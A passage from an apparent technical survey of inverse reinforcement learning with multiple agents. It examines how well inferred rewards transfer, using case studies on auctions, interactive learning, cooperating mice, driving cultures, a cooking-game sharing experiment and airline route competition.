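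Real bidders may not follow the formula. Many people are risk-averse, so they bid more in a first-price auction because they prefer a smaller but likelier gain. Suppose all the bidders maximise the average square root of their gain. The bidder who values the painting at 60 then bids 40 against one rival. An analyst who assumes that she maximises her average gain expects her to bid half her valuation, and so infers a valuation of 80. The table compares her true bids with the analyst's predictions.

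| Auction | Her bid | Predicted from the inferred valuation | Copied bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, one rival (observed) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| First-price, three rivals | 51 | 60 | 40 |
| Second-price | 60 | 80 | 40 |

If the analyst uses the wrong formula, the inferred valuation performs about as badly as copying. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the first auction's bids, because they fit both explanations equally well. Observing the same bidder against different numbers of rivals would reveal it, just as new rivals resolve other ambiguities.

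### Changing the environment for the same players

Freihaut and Ramponi kept the same players in two-agent grid games but changed the environment, either by making moves fail half the time or by adding an obstacle. After the change, policies based on the recovered reward had a smaller Nash gap than copied policies, so each agent had less to gain by deviating.

This result supports the basic case for inferring rewards. The problem is harder than the single robot's crossed wires because both agents have to adapt. However, the result doesn't show how either agent would treat a new partner, and neither do the mean-field tests under changed dynamics.

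### Learning a partner's reward while playing with it

In most of these methods, the observer stays outside the game. A delivery robot at a crossing has to deal with a pedestrian while it is still working out where the pedestrian wants to go. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, study this situation. Their learner receives its own reward but doesn't know its partner's. Earlier work on such interactive problems assumed that the two rewards were either identical or exact opposites, whereas their algorithm, BISIRL, aims to handle any pair of rewards. It repeats four steps:

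1. Compute policies for both players from the current estimates of both rewards.
2. Play the learner's part against the real partner and record what happens.
3. Adjust the estimate of the partner's reward to make the recorded behaviour more probable.
4. Adjust a second set of parameters, which stand in for the learner's own reward, so that the resulting policies earn the learner more.

The last step takes a lot of computation to do exactly, because any change to the learner's parameters also changes the partner's behaviour and therefore the inferred reward. Mao and colleagues estimate the effect by shifting all the parameters at once, slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and comparing the results.

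In principle, this set-up supplies the variation that the identification proofs require, because the learner keeps changing its policy and the partner has to respond to many different ones. BISIRL makes limited use of that variation. In each round, it fits the partner's reward only to the newest recordings, and it chooses policies to increase the learner's reward rather than to reveal more about the partner.

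Mao and colleagues tested the algorithm in four simulated games. In the deception game, two agents, treated as one learner, hide a target from an adversary. In the StarCraft game, two units fight a stronger enemy together. In another game, a robot and a pedestrian meet at a crossing, and in the last, a defender protects a network of eight computers from an attacker. The table gives the learner's average return. The last two columns are for two methods, one that assumes both players share a reward and another that learns from a fixed set of recordings.

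| Game | Both rewards known | BISIRL | Shared reward assumed | Fixed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Crossing | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

In every game, BISIRL performed within 5% of play with both rewards known. The StarCraft game provides little evidence about mixed motives, because its two players share a reward and all the methods scored similarly. The crossing is more informative, since assuming a shared reward there more than doubled the robot's losses.

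In the deception game, the method using fixed recordings did surprisingly better, by a wide margin, than players who knew both rewards. This is probably because of how Mao and colleagues evaluate the results. They compute both players' policies from the inferred rewards and score those policies with the true rewards, so the learner plays against a model of the adversary rather than the adversary itself. With fixed recordings, the modelled adversary earned −22.19, compared with −18.91 for an adversary pursuing its true reward, so the learner's high score may reflect an adversary that plays badly. Mao and colleagues aim only to match the full-knowledge score, which they treat as an upper bound because it relies on information that BISIRL lacks.

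The partner's reward, the number of players and the rules stayed the same throughout. The experiments show that a learner can build a model of one partner during play. They do not show that it could use the inferred reward to predict how that partner would treat someone else.

Another reason for caution is that the derivation of BISIRL doesn't establish that the algorithm assigns each player the right share of the total reward. Mao and colleagues derive the gradients using a joint policy that maximises the sum of the two rewards, plus a bonus for randomness. Only the sum affects behaviour in such a model, so moving a unit of reward from the pedestrian to the robot would change nothing, and players with exactly opposed interests would act at random. The experiments compute policies with multi-agent reinforcement learning instead, so the scores don't depend on this assumption in the same way.

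### Inferring payoffs from agents that are still learning

A platform or a city may pay or charge its users according to a rule that outsiders can't see. *DIML* tries to infer such a rule from the users' actions while they are still learning how to respond to it. The method assumes that every agent keeps a score Q for each of its actions and updates all of them after every round:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × u(a, others' last actions)

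Here u is the payoff that action a would have earned against what the others just did, and the learning rate α sets how quickly old experience loses weight. The agent chooses its next action using the quantal response formula with precision λ, but explores at random a small part of the time. A neural network represents the unknown payoffs. The algorithm runs the agents' learning process forward using the payoffs from a candidate network, then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable.

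The two robots from the background section show why watching agents learn helps an observer infer their rewards. Going right is worth 1 to a robot that does so alone and 0.2 if both do, while going left is always worth 0.4. Let α = 0.5 and λ = 5, let both scores start at 0, and leave out the random exploration. If the other robot has just gone left, the first robot's scores become 0.5 for right and 0.2 for left, and it goes right with a probability of 82%. If the other robot has just gone right, the scores become 0.1 and 0.2, and the probability is 38%. An observer who knows α and λ can work out from these two probabilities that going right is worth 0.6 more than going left when the other robot is on the left, and 0.2 less when it is on the right. The observer could infer only an average of these two differences from robots that had settled into a single equilibrium.

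The theorem in *DIML* covers a simpler model, in which each agent responds directly to the others' current actions. If λ is known, the data determine the payoff differences between an agent's own actions for each combination of the others' actions that occurs, but if λ is unknown, they determine these differences only up to scale. The data don't determine the differences for combinations that never occur.

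The extra information depends on strong assumptions about how people learn. The modelled agents know what every action they didn't take would have earned, but a commuter who took the toll road may never find out how long the free road would have taken. The analyst also needs the right learning parameters. In the simulations, a version of the method with the wrong ones predicted new behaviour badly in all the small games.

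To test whether the inferred payoffs could predict behaviour, the experiments changed the agents' learning rate, precision and amount of exploration, then compared behaviour under the true and inferred payoffs. The payoff rule and the number of agents stayed the same, so the test covers faster, slower or noisier learners, but not new rules or players with new goals.

The simplest game had four agents with five actions each, and its payoffs came from a neural network with random weights. *DIML* made smaller errors in this game than a method that stores a separate payoff for every joint action. Two other games had three agents with seven actions each and payoffs based on congestion charges or contributions to a public good. In these games, a model that already contained the correct economic formula recovered the payoffs almost perfectly and did better than the neural network model. This agrees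 with the auction results, where the formula was also known to be correct.

The largest games had between 40 and 300 agents, and each agent's payoff depended on its own action and on how many agents chose each action. Errors in the inferred payoffs stayed very small at every size, but errors in the predicted joint behaviour grew with the number of agents. Part of this growth may come from the measure, because the statistical distance between two joint distributions adds up over agents who choose independently, so the same small error per agent can give a larger total in a larger group. These games used one payoff function for all agents, so they didn't require hundreds of separate rewards. The experiment also didn't apply payoffs inferred from 40 agents to games with 300.

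To predict the effect of a new rule from such payoffs, an analyst would have to separate the rule's contribution from people's own preferences, as the auction formula separates the price from the valuation. For example, drivers' payoffs under a road toll combine the toll with what they think their time is worth. *DIML* infers the combination, which is enough for an auditor who wants to know what incentives the current toll creates, but not enough to predict behaviour under a new one.

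### Transfer tests with agents that act alone

Experiments with one agent at a time have tested larger changes, and they can measure the result more precisely because they don't have to find an equilibrium. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) infers separate rewards for many agents in the same environment. It assumes that every agent's choice tendencies are a weighted mixture of a few shared patterns. If a viewer never reaches a catalogue's horror films, the method can learn the relevant patterns from other viewers and estimate her weights from the choices she did make.

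The transfer test used a simulated recommender system in which users tire of topics they have seen often. After inferring the rewards, the researchers made each user's favourite genre increasingly rare among the recommendations, which put users in situations where they had rarely been observed. They then computed the best behaviour under the inferred rewards and scored that behaviour with the true rewards.

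Copying did well when the recommendations were unchanged and got worse as they moved away from the originals. For two methods that infer each user's reward separately, the score fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time spent in states where that user had not been observed. The pooled method showed no clear decline, with an estimated change of +2.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

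Another experiment supports the proposed explanation. When the researchers deleted observations from the agents that revealed most about a particular shared pattern, the error in that pattern grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting those agents. The error therefore depended on which agents had visited a state, not just on how many observations there were.

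The simulation suited the method because all the rewards were built from four underlying preferences. The researchers also ran the transfer test in only one of their three environments. In the navigation and driving tasks, plausible changes to the dynamics didn't put the agents in situations different enough from those already observed.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, ask how a teacher who knows the true reward should convey it. The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two paths, correct a path or press an emergency stop. With a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, each piece of feedback gives one or more inequalities:

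w · (features of the preferred path − features of the other path) ≥ 0

Here w contains the unknown weights. A layout limits which inequalities are available. If no path in a maze touches lava, feedback from that maze can't show how bad lava is. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows feature differences that can't be built from those in the first, some wrong reward will satisfy all possible feedback from the first environment and fail in the second.

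Their algorithm first picks a small set of layouts that together make all the available inequalities possible, then picks feedback within those layouts to cover the inequalities. In each of two domains, a plain grid and a grid with lava, they generated 50 layouts with the same true reward and held back 10 for testing. With the algorithm's choices, the learner lost no return on the new layouts in the plain grid and almost none in the lava grid. With the same amount of randomly chosen feedback, it lost a clear amount of return. The algorithm also needed slightly fewer layouts. With demonstrations, it averaged 4.3 in the plain grid and 5.5 in the lava grid, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random choices.

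These results show how well a reward can transfer when a teacher knows it, the features are correct and the new layouts resemble the old ones. Someone who only watches other people has none of these advantages. Villin and colleagues remove the first advantage by letting a learner that doesn't know the reward choose where to observe an expert. A robotics laboratory can easily change the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, as they note, but replacing an airline's competitors is much harder.

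The single-agent tests also leave out the agents' effects on one another. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a closed train line, after which commuters choose new routes according to how they value speed, cost and crowding. Suppose 1,000 of them dislike crowds, and a bus line was nearly empty before the closure. A method that handles each commuter separately, with crowding fixed at its old level, could predict that all 1,000 will take the bus. That forecast could be wrong even if all the inferred preferences were correct, because so many new riders would crowd the bus.

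One could treat each set of partners as another environment and choose which partners to observe the way Larian and colleagues choose layouts. The features would have to describe what the partners do, or the learner could never infer from the feedback how much their actions matter. Unlike a grid layout, partners may change their behaviour in response to the learner, so a held-out test would have to let the new partners adapt to the agent before scoring the inferred reward.

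## Rewards inferred from recorded behaviour of people, animals and firms

Researchers who study real mice, drivers or airlines don't know the true reward, so they have to check inferred rewards indirectly. They can test whether an inferred reward predicts recordings the algorithm hasn't seen, compare it with other evidence about the same subjects, such as brain activity, or infer it again from another group or place and see whether it stays the same.

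Checking whether an inferred reward predicts unseen recordings is the easiest test, but it gives the weakest evidence of transfer, since a policy that only copies the recorded behaviour may predict them just as well. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a reward carries over only if it reflects a stable preference and not local congestion, the opportunities a city offers, or sensor artefacts. Suppose the main roads in one city are jammed all day, so drivers use the back streets. An analyst whose features include road type but not traffic will infer that drivers dislike main roads. The inferred reward will predict new trips in the same city well, but it will be wrong in a city where the main roads are clear.

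Real subjects may also depart from the assumed model of noisy choice. Haynam and colleagues, who used simulated experts, acknowledge that people may have biases that such a model can't capture. If a driver takes a slow road purely out of habit, the algorithm will infer that she likes it.

### Leaders and followers among mice

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied MA-UITD to recordings of five pairs of mice. The two mice in each pair had to go to the same reward zone in an arena to earn a reward. Over training, each pair settled into stable roles, with one mouse leading and the other following.

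A mouse's reward could depend on almost anything in the arena, and Zhang and colleagues note that this would leave the inference severely underconstrained. They therefore allowed only three parts:

r = f(own position) + g(partner's position) + h(distance between the mice)

The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own position, while the followers' depended more on closeness to their partner than on position. At a distance of 0.07, the followers' reward for closeness was higher than the leaders' (paired t-test, P = 0.026).

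With just five pairs, a test that uses only the direction of each difference can't give a two-sided P value below 0.0625, even if every follower has a higher value than its leader. The result therefore depends on the t-test's assumption that the differences are roughly normally distributed. Zhang and colleagues also inferred rewards over a range of distances but report a test at only one. Comparing position with closeness within each animal is safer than comparing animals with each other, because an inferred reward also gets larger when an animal behaves more consistently.

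The finding follows partly from how the roles are defined. A follower is a mouse that goes where its partner goes, so almost any method would associate it with closeness. MA-UITD adds the explanation that the follower values closeness for its own sake, but the choice of features makes this explanation hard to test.

Suppose a follower cares only about the reward it gets when both mice are in the zone. The formula can't express this, because it adds up separate parts and has no term for being in the zone and close to the partner at once. The table shows the least-squares approximation that adds one part for the zone and one for closeness, assuming the four situations are equally common.

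| Follower's situation | True reward | Closest sum of separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| In the zone, partner close | 1 | 0.75 |
| In the zone, partner far away | 0 | 0.25 |
| Outside the zone, partner close | 0 | 0.25 |
| Outside the zone, partner far away | 0 | −0.25 |

Outside the zone, the approximation gives 0.5 more for being close to the partner, although the true reward there is 0 either way. Adding a term for the partner's position doesn't make the formula exact. MA-UITD fits behaviour rather than rewards, so its numbers would differ, but a mouse that only wants the payout could still appear to enjoy company. If one mouse could collect the reward alone, a mouse that values company would keep following its partner, while one that only wants the payout would go to the zone by itself.

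The model of the mice also leaves out their past, because its state consists of the two animals' neck positions, without their speed, direction or earlier rewards. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, point out that animals decide partly based on their history, and cite experiments in which mice's decisions depended on their earlier choices and rewards. If a mouse returns to a zone because it was rewarded there a minute ago, a reward based only on position will represent this as a lasting preference for the zone.

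Zhang and colleagues report no prediction score on unseen recordings of the mice, so the main support comes from the experiment that produced the recordings, which Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) described in *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*. When they disrupted activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the pairs cooperated less well, particularly if the disrupted mouse was the follower. The mice also changed how they weighed cues about themselves and their partners. This fits the idea that leaders and followers rely on different information.

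Cheng and colleagues also inferred value functions with a multi-agent IRL method and could decode them from activity in the same brain area. This is limited support for the inferred values, because if the neurons represent the partner's position, a decoder can recover many functions of that position, including ones unrelated to what the mouse wants. A stricter test would be whether the inferred values predict brain activity better than position and distance do. The two studies are also not independent, because three of the five people who developed MA-UITD worked on the experiment.

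### What a subject wants and what it expects

A mouse may approach its partner because it likes company or because it expects the partner to lead it to the reward. MA-UITD assumes that each animal's expectations match what the others did. Some researchers infer the expectations along with the rewards.

One way to do this is with a *level-k* model. A level-0 driver ignores everyone else, a level-1 driver responds to others as if they were level 0, a level-2 driver responds to others as if they were level 1, and so on. In 2021, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun applied a noisy version of this model to driving data, inferring both the drivers' rewards and how deeply they reason about each other. Zhang and colleagues note that the method has to solve a planning problem for each level in turn and is limited in handling continuous positions and speeds.

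The assumed level can change the inferred reward. Suppose a driver can merge in front of an approaching car or wait. Waiting is worth 0 to her, merging is worth 1 if the other car brakes, and a near miss is worth −c if it doesn't. An observer sees her merge.

- If she is at level 1, she expects the other car to keep its speed, so merging is worth −c to her. She would merge only if c were negative, which would mean that she enjoys near misses.
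- If she is at level 2 and expects the other car to brake nine times out of ten, merging is worth 0.9 − 0.1c. Her choice then shows only that c is below 9.

Suppose she moves to a city where other drivers brake only one time in ten, and she learns this. An analyst who assumed level 1 will predict that she keeps merging. Under the level-2 explanation, she will merge only if c is below about 0.11, so she will probably wait. The analyst can't distinguish the two explanations from one observed merge, but could do so from her behaviour in the second city.

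*Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*, a bioRxiv preprint by Yusi Chen and colleagues, revised in 2026, also models several levels of reasoning. In simulated foraging, the method recovered the true values and the agents' beliefs about each other's strategies. The researchers then applied it to people who had to cooperate in a hallway task. The inferred maps of their goals changed as they became more skilled. A separate map of their interaction was related to key states of the task, although the method had no access to the rules.

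In a non-cooperative task with monkeys, the animals' inferred predictions about one another correlated with their social hierarchy. This outside evidence supports the inferred beliefs more than the inferred rewards. The hallway results also suggest a difficulty for transfer, because if a person's goal map changes with practice, a map from an early session may mispredict behaviour in a later one even when the partner and the rules stay the same.

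### Driving in simulators and in other countries

Traffic researchers sometimes need realistic simulated drivers and are not trying to learn what real drivers want. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses adversarial IRL to infer a reward from real driving data. It calls this reward a surrogate and uses it to train simulated drivers to behave like the recorded ones.

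The paper's treatment of added constants shows why such a reward is hard to interpret as a preference. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not affect behaviour if all episodes last equally long, but it does if a driver can end an episode early by failing. With a reward of −0.1 at every step, a simulated driver would do best to fail at once, while with +0.1 it would do best to survive as long as possible. The training method therefore shifts the rewards towards an average that the researchers choose, so the strength of the simulated driver's incentive to keep going depends partly on their choice rather than on the recorded driving.

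*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with transfer more directly. It splits the value of an action into a pattern that human drivers share and weights for the local driving culture:

Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w

Here Ψ contains successor features, as in MA-UITD. In principle, a company with a lot of data from one country and little from another could keep Ψ and fit only w to the second country, which requires far fewer local recordings.

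This works only if the same action has similar consequences in both places. But Ψ also depends on how the other drivers in the recordings behaved. If drivers in the new country seldom let others in, edging into a lane will no longer open a gap, and changing w may not correct the error. The method would then treat a difference in other drivers' behaviour as a difference in the driver's own values.

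### Sharing onions with a partner

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, inferred rewards from people in two groups and tested those rewards in new situations. They recruited 300 US residents online, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Each participant cooked onion soup in a simplified version of Overcooked, next to a second cook whose onions were further from the stove. The participant could help by leaving onions on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time to earn points. Participants didn't know that the second cook was a computer program.

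In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants 0.14 (P < 0.001). The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so people within each group differed by much more than the two averages did. A reward inferred for a group describes its average behaviour and would poorly predict how most individual members behave.

Oliveira and colleagues used IRL to infer one reward from each group's recordings. They report that agents trained on these rewards reproduced the groups' average levels of sharing. The agents also generalised to variations of the kitchen and to a new task that required altruistic decisions. Few studies of real people go this far beyond the recorded situation. But the partner followed a script, so this was one-agent IRL, which avoids the problem of separating two people's rewards when each responds to the other.

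The experiment also shows how much people's generosity can depend on whether a partner has helped them before. In the second round, the participants switched to the harder kitchen, and Oliveira and colleagues randomly assigned half of them a partner who shared onions and half a partner who never did. In the third round, the participants returned to the easier kitchen, with the original kind of partner. Those who had received help now shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while those who hadn't shared about as many as before.

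The kitchen, the rules and the partner's programmed behaviour were the same in the first and third rounds. An analyst who inferred a fixed value of sharing from the first round would have underestimated how much people shared in the third if they had been helped in between. A better model might include a preference for returning favours, even to someone other than the original helper. The state would then have to include how others had treated each person, which the kitchen's layout doesn't show. Villin and Dimitrakakis observe that emotions, temperament and affection also influence how people interact and often conflict with their underlying preferences.

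### American Airlines and Southwest

Firms keep better records than most people, but those records may contain even less variation for the analyst to use. In September 2026, Liu and Lin applied their theory of rival variation to American Airlines' decisions about which routes to fly, with Southwest as the rival. They present the study as a check on what such data can reveal, not as an estimate of how much competition from Southwest costs American.

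The data come from US government records of flights between the forty largest cities from 2016 to 2019. An airline counted as active on a route in a quarter if it flew at least twelve times. The final data covered 241 routes where both American and Southwest appear, with 2,204 combinations of route and quarter. Southwest was active in 95.4% of these, which leaves only about 100 observations of American without Southwest.

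A route's state consists of its demand (low, medium or high) and whether each airline was active in the previous quarter, which makes 12 states. American's payoff can also depend on both airlines' current actions, so there are 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 unknown payoffs. To obtain different policies for its rival, Southwest, Liu and Lin divided the data into six groups by period and route length and estimated Southwest's behaviour separately in each.

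The resulting equations determine 42 of the 48 independent combinations of the unknown payoffs. The maximum is 47 because of the added constant. This count can overstate how informative the data are because it ignores sampling error. When Liu and Lin used a finer division into 60 states, the equations still determined 192 of 240 combinations, even though the typical pairing of state and group had no observations.

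Confidence intervals give a very different impression. Liu and Lin measure payoffs in logit units, where one extra unit multiplies the odds of flying a route by about 2.7. American's observed choices span 8.9 units, about the distance from a 1% to a 99% chance of flying. The table gives the width of the 95% interval for the best-measured payoff contrast of each kind.

| Assumption about American's payoff | Contrast that doesn't involve Southwest's current action | Contrast that does |
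|---|---|---|
| Southwest's current action doesn't matter | 0.29 | |
| Southwest's current action can matter in any way | 9.0 | 52.7 |

An interval of 52.7 is almost six times as wide as the range of American's behaviour, and the other contrasts that depend on Southwest are probably even less certain. The analyst can get a precise answer, as in the first column, by assuming that Southwest's current action is irrelevant. Without this assumption, even the best-measured contrast that doesn't involve Southwest has an interval as wide as the range of behaviour.

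The data also don't reject the assumption that Southwest has no effect on American's payoffs. Liu and Lin's test statistic was 87.5, below the cut-off of 106.0. A simpler calculation, which estimates the sampling error once and then holds it fixed, gave 120.9, which would have led to rejection. An analyst who used it could have concluded that Southwest affects American's payoffs, but the more careful test leaves the question open.

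More routes of the same kind would help very little. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing it from 52.7 to 8.9 would take about (52.7/8.9)² ≈ 35 times as much information. Liu and Lin caution that this is a benchmark and not a literal number of routes, but 35 times the 241 routes would be more than 8,400, and forty cities have only 780 possible pairs. Even with 35 times the information, the interval would be as wide as the full range of American's behaviour. By the same scaling, about six times as much variation in Southwest's behaviour would narrow the interval by the same amount.

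Some of the apparent variation in the records is noise. The typical combination of state and group has eight observations. If Southwest flies with 90% probability everywhere, chance alone will often produce eight active quarters out of eight in one group and six out of eight in another. With 12 states and six groups, Southwest's policies differed more than such noise would explain, but they didn't in three of the five divisions that Liu and Lin tried.

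Some of the remaining differences between the groups may also bias the result. The groups differ in route length, fuel prices and types of route, which can change American's payoffs as well as Southwest's behaviour. An analyst would learn more from a smaller set of routes that Southwest had left for reasons unrelated to American's costs or demand, such as a fault in aircraft that only Southwest flies.
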